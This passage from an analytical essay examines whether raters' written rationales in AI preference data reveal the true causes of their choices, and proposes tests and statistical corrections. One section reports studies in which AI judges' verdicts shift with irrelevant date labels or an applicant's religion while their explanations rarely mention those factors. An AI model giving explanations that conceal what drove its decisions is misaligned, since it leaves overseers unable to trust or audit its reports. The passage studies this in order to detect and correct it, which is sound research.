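The result shows that people often write about something that distinguishes the responses, but the figure doesn't measure the share of raters who knew why they chose. A feature is active when the two responses differ in it, whether or not the difference affects choices. The language model was also told to ignore direction, so a rater who praised a response's sustainable options would count as a match, even though such options usually made a response less likely to win.

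The same data could support the sharper comparison. Each feature matched between 32 and 866 of the 5,000 explanations. A researcher could recount these matches, including only explanations that praised a feature of the chosen response or criticized a feature of the rejected one, and compare the new counts with the features' weights.

### Planting a cause

An experimenter can avoid most of the problems with correlations by adding a feature to randomly selected responses, so that the feature isn't correlated with accuracy or anything else about them.

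In a hypothetical experiment, some raters compare responses A and B in plain text, and half choose A. Other raters see the same pair with headings and bold type added to A. Of these, 60% choose A, but only 2% mention formatting in their rationales.

Formatting changed at least 10 of every 100 choices. At most 2 of those 10 came with a rationale that mentioned formatting, so at least 80% of the changed choices went unexplained. The real share could be higher, since the two raters who mentioned formatting might have picked A anyway. Formatting could also have led 15 raters to switch to A and 5 to switch away from it, for the same net gain of 10. It would then have changed 20 choices, and at least 18 of them would have gone unexplained.

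The usual formula for the number of comparisons needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.6, the number of comparisons needed per group is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 384. A slightly more cautious version of the formula gives 387, so about 390 per group is a sensible target. Detecting a shift of 5 points instead of 10 would take roughly four times as many. The experimenter also needs more comparisons if each rater judges many pairs, because choices by the same person aren't independent.

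Detecting a shift takes much less data than measuring how much of it went unexplained. With 390 comparisons per group, the 95% interval for the 10-point shift runs from about 3 to 17 points, and the interval for the 2% of raters who mention formatting runs from about 1% to 4%. If the true values were 3 points and 4%, the rationales could account for the whole shift. With 4,000 comparisons per group, the interval for the shift narrows to about 8 to 12 points, which gives much stronger support to the claim that some of the shift went unexplained.

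The experiment can also show which words raters use instead of naming the feature that influenced their choice. If "clearer" appears in 20% of rationales in the plain group and 27% in the formatted group, the formatting is responsible for the extra 7 points. The raters may have written "clearer" because they liked bold type, or the headings may have made the response clearer. An experimenter could check by testing how well people understand each version. Response order is a better feature to manipulate, because moving a response from first to second place can't improve it. Many developers could run that test with little effort by randomizing the order.

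Psychologists have used planted causes in this way for decades. In one study that Nisbett and Wilson describe, 81 students memorized pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Learning the word pairs raised the average frequency of the intended answers, in this case "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

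When the experimenters asked directly, about a third of the students said that the words had probably influenced them. To check these answers, the experimenters divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number whom the words had influenced. This "awareness ratio" ranged from 0 to 244% for different words, so for some words far more students claimed an influence than had probably experienced one. In the formatting example, the ratio is 2/10, or 20%. If the experimenter asked every rater whether formatting had mattered and 30 in 100 said yes, the ratio would rise to 300%, and the extra answers would probably be guesses. The experimenter should therefore collect the ordinary rationale before asking any direct question.

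Planted causes test only one feature at a time, and raters may react oddly to a clumsy edit. They also can't identify which raters' choices the planted feature changed, because nobody can judge the same pair a second time without being influenced by the first. Secretly swapping the chosen response reveals individual false explanations, but only from people whom the experimenter has misled.

### Asking people who did not make the choice

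Another test is to ask outsiders to guess the raters' reasons. If the guesses are as accurate as the raters' own explanations, the raters may be drawing only on beliefs that the outsiders share.

Nisbett and Wilson report the best-known version, an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counselor in a crisis center. The experimenters independently varied whether the file said she was attractive, had excellent academic credentials, had been in a serious car accident, or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and whether participants expected to meet her. Participants judged the applicant on four qualities and said how much each of these five factors had affected each judgment. Outsiders who never saw the file estimated the same effects from one-line descriptions.

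| Judgment | Correlation of participants' reports with outsiders' guesses | Correlation of participants' reports with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The participants largely agreed with the outsiders about all four judgments but were right only about intelligence. Even on that judgment they did no better than the outsiders, so they didn't meet Nisbett and Wilson's standard for self-insight.

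The correlations are weaker evidence than they appear because each compares only five averages, one for each detail. With five points, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Averaging also hides what individual participants knew. If one participant knew that the coffee had put her off and another knew that it had charmed her, their reports would average to almost no effect.

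Even a perfect match between the participants' answers and the outsiders' guesses wouldn't prove the participants wrong. The outsiders' guesses about intelligence had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual effects, so the two groups largely agreed because they were right. Similarly, if a response gets a date wrong, a rater and an outsider will both mention the date. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that using such similarity as evidence against self-knowledge confounds the test. Two people can agree because they share a mistaken belief, or because one knows the answer and the other guessed it.

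A test for distortion in preference data would have two groups of outsiders guess the raters' reasons. The first group would read only a summary, for example that a rater preferred a three-paragraph answer about bread to a three-sentence one. If they write "more accurate" as often as the raters do, that rationale can be produced without reading the responses. The second group would read both responses and be told which one the rater preferred. Their guesses would probably be closer to the raters' rationales, but this could be because the answer's length made it seem more accurate to them too, so it would reveal less about where the rationales came from.

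The test is most useful when the experimenter has planted a cause and so knows part of the right answer. If 15 in 100 raters mention the added formatting and only 2 in 100 outsiders do, the raters seem to know something about their choices that the outsiders don't. In the word-pair study, the students and outsiders agreed to some extent about which words had influenced the answers, and both groups' estimates correlated slightly negatively with the real effects. Together, these results are much better evidence of a shared mistake than agreement alone.

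If a stranger or a language model can produce the same rationale from the choice, the developer learns little by paying the rater to write it, even if it is true.

### Predicting the rater's later choices

If a rationale reveals something lasting about a rater, it should help predict that rater's later choices. To test this, a researcher can train one model on a rater's past choices and another on the same choices plus the rationales, then compare their predictions for later pairs that neither model has seen. Past choices already reveal a great deal, and a rationale may merely restate them, so only better predictions from the second model are evidence that the rationales add information.

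Movva and colleagues provide a baseline, from ratings alone, that rationales would have to improve on. In the Community Alignment dataset, raters differed most in whether they preferred prose or lists. The team estimated that 18% preferred prose, although raters in general strongly preferred lists. They used up to 16 conversations from each rater to adjust the weight on this one feature, which improved predictions of the rater's other choices by up to 1.1% on a standard measure of ranking accuracy.

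A written rationale might help reveal a rater's preferences when the developer has few ratings. Suppose 18% of raters prefer prose and pick it 65% of the time, while the rest pick it 35% of the time. After a rater picks prose once, the chance that they prefer it rises from 18% to 29%. If the rater also writes "easier to read without bullet points", which 30% of raters who prefer prose and 5% of the others would write after picking it, the chance rises to 71%. That comment raises the chance about as much as three more choices of prose would. These numbers are invented, apart from the 18%, and the rationale's advantage would shrink as ratings accumulated.

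Testing on new choices is essential. Findeis and colleagues wrote short personal constitutions for two Chatbot Arena users, from 9 choices by one and 12 by the other. Each constitution fitted its own user better than the other user, but the team had too few choices to set any aside for testing, so it couldn't tell a lasting preference from a coincidence in those pairs. Chen and colleagues did test on separate choices in PRISM, and found that requests about length and comments on style from a person's other conversations barely helped predict them.

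A rationale can help predict a rater's later choices and still be wrong about the reason for them. If a rater writes "accurate" whenever they choose a response for its length, the word will help predict that they will choose long responses in future. The model would learn what the word means for that rater, which is valuable, but a developer who took it literally would be misled. A rationale may also influence later choices, since a rater who has just written "I prefer short answers" might pick the next short answer to be consistent.

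A true rationale can also fail the test. "Response A gives the wrong date" may be why the rater rejected A, but it does little to predict their next choice between two poems. Failure is therefore stronger evidence against a claim about the rater's general taste than against a comment on a single response. Researchers should also run the test with rationales from other raters who made the same choices. If those improve prediction just as much, the improvement comes from better descriptions of the responses rather than from the rater's self-knowledge.

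### Auditing a trained judge

Testing with planted causes works even better on AI judges than on people, because an experimenter can give a judge the same pair twice, with one feature changed, and the judge will have no memory of the first time. The experimenter can then see which verdicts changed and read the rationale the judge wrote for each.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* tested six general-purpose models on 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of creative texts. Besides labels for human and AI authors, the experimenters used labels that dated one response to 1950 and the other to 2025, then swapped the dates. The table shows results for four of the judges. "Shift" is how much more often a judge picked the first response when it had the newer date, and "mentions" is the share of explanations that referred to the dates.

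| Judge | Factual: shift | Factual: mentions | Creative: shift | Creative: mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
| Llama3-70B | 37 points | 0% | 14 points | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37 points | 46% | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |

Claude 3 Haiku had the largest shift on creative texts, 71 points, and never mentioned the dates. An earlier test of GPT-4o and Gemini, *The Silent Judge* (2025), also found that explanations never mentioned the labels. Gemma and Qwen often mentioned the dates when they judged factual answers, but their verdicts still shifted by over 30 points. A judge that names an irrelevant feature is easier to supervise, but it isn't necessarily less biased. Both models almost never mentioned the dates when they judged creative writing, so a developer who audits a judge on factual questions can't assume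 that its explanations will mention irrelevant features as often when it judges stories.

These judges are older models, and none had special training on human rationales. The experimenters also told them to give a verdict and then a short reason, so the judges may have been defending a decision they had already made. The figures for mentions cover all the explanations, including those for verdicts that never changed, so they don't show how often a judge named the dates when the dates changed its verdict.

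*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. A language model read about 30 cases for each task and suggested features that might affect the decision. For each feature, it wrote two versions of a case, one with more of the feature and one with less. The team checked the tested model's explanations only where its decision differed between the two versions. They flagged a feature if it reliably moved decisions in one direction and the tested model cited it in no more than 30% of those cases. A feature counted as cited if the model gave it as a reason or dismissed it as irrelevant, but not if the model only repeated it from the application.

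Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, treating the level of debt as a serious obstacle, and approved the other, treating the same level as acceptable. Across 2,500 applications, membership of a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, and the model cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

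The models often stated their reasons, though. The results tables cover features that the team flagged in at least one model. The team ruled out 83% of the unflagged combinations of model and feature in these tables because the model had cited the feature too often for it to count as hidden. The flagged effects are also small, and the 95% confidence interval includes zero for about a third of them.

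The same procedure would suit a judge trained on human rationales. Suppose a developer takes 500 pairs and writes a paragraph for each response that only repeats what it has already said. The judge sees each pair twice, once with the padding on response A and once with it on response B. In an invented result, 60 verdicts follow the padding, 20 go against it, and the other 420 stay the same. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues also use, compares the two kinds of change:

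(60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 20

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If the developer tests 20 features, a simple correction for multiple tests raises the threshold to about 9.1, and the test value of 20 is still well above that. The developer should also run some unchanged pairs twice, because a judge that samples its answers at random will sometimes change its verdict on an identical pair.

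The next step is to read the critiques for the 80 pairs whose verdicts changed. If the judge cites length in 8 of them, it has named the cause of the change 10% of the time. If it calls the padded response "more accurate" in most of the 60 pairs where its verdict switched to that response, those critiques are false, since the padding added no facts, and they would reveal that length is driving the judge's verdicts.

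To find out whether the rationales were responsible, the developer would need to train a second judge on the same ratings without them. If padding shifts both judges' verdicts equally but only the first judge gives "more accurate" as its reason, the rationales probably taught it how to explain its preference for length. If padding shifts the first judge's verdicts less, the rationales may have taught it to give more weight to content. Showing the padded pairs to human raters would then reveal whether either judge learned its preference for length from people or developed it during training.

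## How the distortion can be corrected

A developer who finds that length affects ratings, but that raters rarely mention it in their rationales, can ask them different questions, adjust their answers for what they tend to leave out, or limit what a model learns from those answers. Much of the testing so far has used simulated cars and imaginary mushrooms rather than chatbot responses, and several of the remedies below are only proposals.

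### Asking about concrete properties

The simplest change is to ask raters a concrete question, such as "Was the response too short, about right or too long?", in addition to "Why did you prefer this response?" Both sides of the debate over Nisbett and Wilson's paper accept that raters can report impressions, such as that a response was too long. Raters are less reliable at reporting causes, which they would have to do to answer "Did the length influence you?" Either question should come after the ordinary rationale.

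PRISM gives some reason to expect that concrete questions would help. Chen and colleagues used a single model to relate how much each participant rewarded length to two kinds of self-report. One was the participant's requests for shorter or longer answers, and the other was their relative priorities among the seven surveyed qualities, such as caring more about factuality than creativity. The requests remained associated with how much participants rewarded length, while the priorities added no detectable information.

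But PRISM participants volunteered those requests. Someone who raises length unprompted may care about it more than someone who ticks a box, so direct questions could be less informative. Chen and colleagues recommend checking answers to direct questions against people's later choices, but this is still only a proposal.

Another proposal is to ask raters for the smallest edit that would reverse their choice. The rater who called the longer answer on bread "more accurate" might reply, "Add a paragraph about yeast to the short one." A writer could then make two versions of the short answer, one with that paragraph and one with a paragraph that only repeats what the answer already says. If new raters like the repetitive version as much as the informative one, length probably influenced the original choice more than the information about yeast did.

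This question is useful because it turns an explanation into a prediction that someone can test. However, the edit a rater names may be unrelated to why they chose the response. Inserting an obvious error would reverse almost any choice, including one made for length. Removing the main reason for a choice may also leave the choice unchanged. In the reporting-model example, the chosen response had an advantage of 2.2, of which length contributed 1.2. Making the responses equally long would leave an advantage of 1.0, and the rater would still choose the same one 73% of the time. The rater could truthfully say that shortening it wouldn't change their mind, although length contributed more than anything else.

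### Asking which feature mattered

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, tested a more direct question in teaching a simulated car how a person likes it to drive. Users watched two short drives, chose the better one, and then picked the feature most responsible for their preference from a list of seven that included speed, distance from other cars and position in the lane.

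The algorithm treats both answers as evidence about the same hidden weights. It handles the choice with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula. For the named feature, it assumes

P(user names feature f) = exp(β × contribution of f) / sum of exp(β × contribution) over all features

A feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by how much the two drives differ in it. A larger β means the user more reliably names the feature that contributed most. The algorithm multiplies the probabilities of the two answers, so it gives the most support to weights that make both the choice and the stated reason likely.

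This is already a joint model of ratings and reasons, but it assumes that people report every feature equally readily. With β at 2.5, the value that Basu and colleagues used to simulate imperfect users, the formula predicts that raters in the reporting-model example will name length 74% of the time and accuracy 16%. (Their rewards are on a different scale, so this is only an illustration.) In fact, the raters gave length as 19% of their reasons and accuracy as 73%. An algorithm that used the formula would treat those reasons as strong evidence that accuracy mattered most, and only the raters' choices could correct the error.

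In simulations with 20 different sets of true weights, the algorithm found the right weights with fewer questions when it asked for the feature as well as the choice. When Basu and colleagues simulated users who were worse at naming the right feature than the algorithm expected, performance fell towards the level of learning from choices alone. The simulated errors were random, so this result is reassuring about careless users. Raters who consistently name accuracy when they chose on length could still pull the weights in the wrong direction.

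Ten students then trained the car both ways, answering 20 questions of each type. When they compared the results in ten new traffic situations, they preferred the car trained with feature questions 74% of the time. Real people's stated reasons therefore helped, but the sample was tiny, and few people are embarrassed to state driving preferences such as keeping their distance from other cars.

The feature question may also have improved users' choices. In a pilot study, choices were much more consistent when users had to name a feature as well. If two drives' rewards differ by half a point, users would pick the better one 94% of the time with the feature question and 69% without it, according to the fitted values. Part of this gain probably came from easier comparisons, because the algorithm picked drives that differed in only a few features when the feature question was going to follow.

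A similar list for chatbot responses could include length, layout and friendliness alongside accuracy and clarity. It would give raters words for these features and suggest that any of them is an acceptable answer. The list should also include "I don't know". In one of Basu and colleagues' simulations, letting users skip the feature question raised the probability the algorithm assigned to weights close to the true ones from 0.6 to 0.8.

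### Treating unmentioned features as irrelevant

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun et al., 2024) also draws conclusions from what people don't mention. Participants compared pairs of imaginary mushrooms that each had six features, such as color, shape and smell. They chose one mushroom, said which value of each feature they preferred, and described which features mattered. If someone mentioned only color, the method assumed that the other five features were irrelevant to that choice. It then created new training pairs by swapping those features between the two mushrooms while keeping the person's choice the same.

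Training balances two losses:

loss = (1 − β) × loss on choices between mushrooms + β × loss on preferences between features

Here β sets how much the feature answers count, and 0.5 worked best. In simulations, the combined method reached accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than learning from choices alone, especially when only one of the six features mattered. It also helped with flight bookings, where real people wrote the descriptions and GPT-4 identified the features they mentioned.

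Peng and colleagues then ran the mushroom task with 36 people, 12 for each type of question. The richer questions again produced better reward models, and participants who answered them didn't report significantly more frustration or take significantly longer, although a moderate difference could easily go undetected with groups of 12. But participants were explaining a scoring rule that the experimenters had just taught them, so their choices shouldn't have depended on anything they were unaware of. The flight descriptions have the same limitation, since people wrote them to describe rules that the researchers had generated.

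The method could do harm when applied to the rater who writes "more accurate" about a longer response. It would treat length as irrelevant and create a pair in which the accurate response is shorter and is labelled the winner. The rater for whom length counts twice as much as accuracy would choose that response only 35% of the time, so the new label would misstate the rater's preference. A developer who wants the model to value accuracy might still find the label useful. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that making such pairs from text is harder than swapping the colors of mushrooms.

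### Committing to criteria before seeing the responses

Better questions don't change the rating itself, but another approach is to change how the rater reaches it. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Uhlmann and Cohen found gender bias in hiring for jobs such as police chief, and removed it by having participants commit to hiring criteria before learning an applicant's gender.

A rating tool could do something similar by showing the prompt alone, asking what a good answer needs, and displaying the two responses only after the rater has submitted an answer. For the question about bread, a rater might write that accuracy matters most and that a few sentences are enough. HelpSteer2's ranked priorities also fix some of the criteria in advance, but the company chose them and they are the same for every prompt.

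Committing to criteria in advance would probably work less well against length bias than it did against gender bias. It makes it harder for raters to value thoroughness when they like the longer response and conciseness when they like the shorter one. But a rater who has committed to accuracy can still judge the longer response more accurate because it is longer. Raters might also commit to whatever criteria are easiest to describe, as the people in the poster study seem to have done.

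Even when commitment removes a bias, it doesn't reveal what drove the judgment before. A developer with 40,000 existing ratings can't use it to find out which of them depended on length. To learn something about uncommitted raters, the developer would have to randomly assign new raters to commit or not. If length had a weight of 1.2 without commitment and 0.7 with it, commitment would have reduced it by 0.5, but the developer still wouldn't know which individual choices had changed.

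### Separating explanations from quality audits

Raters who fear losing work have a reason to give safe explanations, so a developer could stop using explanations to judge them. Supervisors would assess raters on comparisons with known errors, while a separate team read the rationales without seeing names. Each rater would keep a random code so researchers could still study one person's rationales together. The developer would lose a convenient way to spot careless work, and some raters might write less if nobody could hold them accountable for their explanations.

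This remedy could recover only the reasons that raters notice but withhold. If the raters in the reporting-model example stated everything they noticed, length would rise from 19% of stated reasons to 33%. Its true share of the contribution is 55%, so even complete candor would close less than half the gap.

Anonymity may not make raters fully candid either. Participants in the mock jury study had no judge to satisfy and still rarely mentioned race. A developer could test the proposal by adding formatting to randomly chosen responses, both when supervisors can read the raters' explanations and when they can't. If formatting changed the same number of choices in both cases but raters mentioned it more often in the second, supervisors' access to the explanations was making raters less frank.

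### A joint model of ratings and rationales

When better questions aren't enough, or the rationales already exist, a developer can try to correct for the reasons that raters leave out. This requires extending the reporting model to cover ratings as well:

P(rating and rationale) = P(rating | weights) × P(rationale | weights, reporting rates)

The developer first estimates the weights from ratings of responses whose features vary at random. Planted-cause tests then provide the reporting rates, which depend on both whether raters notice a cause and whether they are willing to report it. The developer can then use the rationales to help resolve whatever the ratings leave uncertain. The feature questions for the simulated car used a model of this kind with equal reporting rates, but the version with unequal rates is a proposal.

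To correct the stated reasons, the developer divides each feature's share by its reporting rate, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| | Length | Accuracy | Friendliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of stated reasons | 19.4% | 72.6% | 8.1% |
| Reporting rate | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Stated share divided by rate | 161 | 81 | 54 |
| Corrected share | 55% | 27% | 18% |

These are the true shares from the original example. But the correction is only as good as the reporting rates. If the true rate for length is 0.12 and the developer assumes something else, the corrected shares become:

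| Assumed rate for length | Length | Accuracy | Friendliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 71% | 18% | 12% |
| 0.12 (correct) | 55% | 27% | 18% |
| 0.24 | 38% | 38% | 25% |

Length and accuracy appear equally important at 0.24 each, although length contributes twice as much. Errors in estimating the reporting rate matter most for the features that raters report least. Overestimating the rate for length by 0.05 lowers its corrected share by almost 9 points, while underestimating the rate for accuracy by 0.05 lowers it by less than 1.

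Low reporting rates are also hard to measure. The earlier formatting experiment suggests a rate of about 0.20. With 390 comparisons per group, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 0.07 to over 0.50. With 4,000 per group, it still runs from about 0.15 to 0.27.

If raters use one feature's name for another, division isn't enough. In the earlier example of translation, length appeared as "accurate" at a rate of 0.44, and mentions of accuracy rose to 1.068. A developer who knew that rate would first recover the contribution of length, 0.144 / 0.12 = 1.2. They would then subtract the borrowed mentions before correcting accuracy:

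(1.068 − 1.2 × 0.44) / 0.90 = 0.6

This answer is correct, but it also depends on the translation rate. If the developer thought that rate was 0.30, the estimated accuracy would be 0.79, about 30% too high.

The correction can also be circular, since a developer who can already measure every weight from ratings doesn't need to recover the same weights from rationales. It becomes useful when the ratings can't separate two features. For example, if every longer response in a new collection is also more accurate, the developer can measure only the combined contribution of length and accuracy from the ratings, here 1.8. If the reporting rates from an earlier experiment still hold, the corrected rationales divide that total into 1.2 for length and 0.6 for accuracy. With the wrong rate of 0.24, they would give 0.9 for each. The split would be badly wrong, but the total would still be 1.8 because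 the ratings determine it.

Reporting rates may well differ between collections. For two of the AI judges given swapped date labels, they differed between factual and creative texts. A developer should therefore estimate the rates on prompts similar to those in the collection being corrected, using the same guidelines and form.

Estimating separate weights for each rater would be harder still. When Chen and colleagues randomly split each participant's PRISM conversations in half, the importance people gave to a particular reason correlated between 0.55 and 0.76 across the halves, but the weights estimated from their ratings correlated at only 0.02 on average. A developer can therefore learn which reasons a person usually gives long before learning what moves that person's ratings, so weights averaged over many raters are a safer starting point.

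A more realistic model doesn't always work better. Basu and colleagues' algorithm worked well when it simply allowed users to answer "I don't know". After the researchers added a prediction of when users would give that answer, the probability the algorithm gave to weights near the true ones fell to 0.23. They suspect that the prediction interfered with how the algorithm selected its questions.

### Using rationales as a weak signal

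A developer who can't estimate the reporting rates can still limit the influence of rationales during training. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a simulated off-road robot. Human annotators compared 350 pairs of routes and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". A small neural network learned to predict both the choice and the reasons for it:

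loss = choice loss + 0.2 × reason loss + 0.001 × a penalty for large or erratic rewards

The network computes the reward and the predicted reasons separately from the same internal representation. Training on reasons can therefore affect which features of a route the network represents, but predicting the right reason doesn't raise the reward. For a chatbot, learning to predict when raters write "accurate" could still make the network more sensitive to length, if length leads them to write it. The raters' choices would then determine whether length raised the reward.

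The robot reached its goal without a collision in 77.5% of test runs when training included the human reward, compared with 67.5% when training used only the standard task reward. The difference measures the benefit of human feedback as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the reasons contributed.

The weight, 0.2 here, should be chosen by testing several values, including zero, on data kept out of training. Nayak and colleagues kept only 35 pairs, 10% of their comparisons, for validation. At an accuracy of 75%, the standard error would be about 7 percentage points, too large to choose between similar weights. A chatbot developer would probably need several thousand held-out comparisons to detect a gain of 2 points.

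The choice of held-out data matters as much as the amount. If the data consists of ratings from the same raters, tuning will favor whatever predicts those ratings, including a preference for length. A developer who wants accurate responses needs held-out responses that someone has fact-checked.

The experiments with HelpSteer3 critiques are better evidence that real rationales can help in training. But none of them corrected for what raters left out, so they don't test the corrections proposed here.

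### Flagging, dropping or following the stated reason

A more cautious proposal is to use rationales only to find ratings that need review. If a rater calls a response "more accurate" and a fact-checker finds a wrong date in it, another person judges the pair. No model is trained on the rationales, so models can't learn from them the habit of giving respectable reasons. This method requires extra checking and would miss a rater who chose the longer of two equally accurate responses.

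Flagging can also penalize raters for honesty. Suppose a developer removes every rating whose rationale admits to a preference for length. If raters admit to that preference in 12% of the ratings it influenced, the filter removes those ratings and keeps the other 88%. The rationales left would look better, but most of the influence of length on the ratings would remain.

Dropping rationales is the cheapest option and sometimes works well. Wang and colleagues' judge, for example, scored higher when trained on labels alone than when trained on full justifications. But the developer loses the specific faults that good rationales identify, as well as a way to discover new problems. Dropping rationales also doesn't correct biases in the ratings, so an ordinary reward model can still learn to favor long responses. A developer could still collect rationales for a small sample of comparisons and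 use them for research but not training.

When people endorse the standard they name, the developer can train towards it. For accuracy, the developer can have someone check both responses and then label the more accurate one as the winner, whatever the rater chose. The developer could also write pairs in which a short, correct answer beats a long, flawed one. These pairs would be similar to the swapped mushrooms, but would rely on checked facts instead of an inference from silence.

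This correction lowers agreement with raters whenever length and accuracy conflict. Expert checking is also expensive, and many standards can't be checked the way facts can. For example, there is no way to verify which of two bedtime stories is more charming, so in such cases the developer would be replacing the rater's taste with someone else's.

### Testing on simulated raters

Researchers often test methods for learning from explanations on simulated people, because the true weights are known and can be compared with the result. In *Tell me why*, Karalus (2024) let a teacher mark which steps of a robot's behavior mattered most to a preference. The explanations made learning faster, but they came from a program, not a person. The main simulations with cars and mushrooms also derived their explanations from the true weights, sometimes with random errors.

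Explanations from a program of this kind aren't biased by a wish to please an employer or a tendency to mistake length for accuracy. If the program's only errors are random, collecting more explanations will average them out. But if human raters share a preference for respectable reasons, collecting more of their explanations would make the developer more confident in the wrong weights.

Simulations could include this problem. A developer could simulate raters who report length 12% of the time and accuracy 90% of the time, and who sometimes call a longer response "more accurate". Some could also mention features that had no effect, as the readers of *Rabbit, Run* did. The developer would then check whether the method recovers the true weights better than learning from choices alone, and how quickly that advantage disappears as the raters become less candid. The developer would still need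 experiments with people to find realistic reporting rates.
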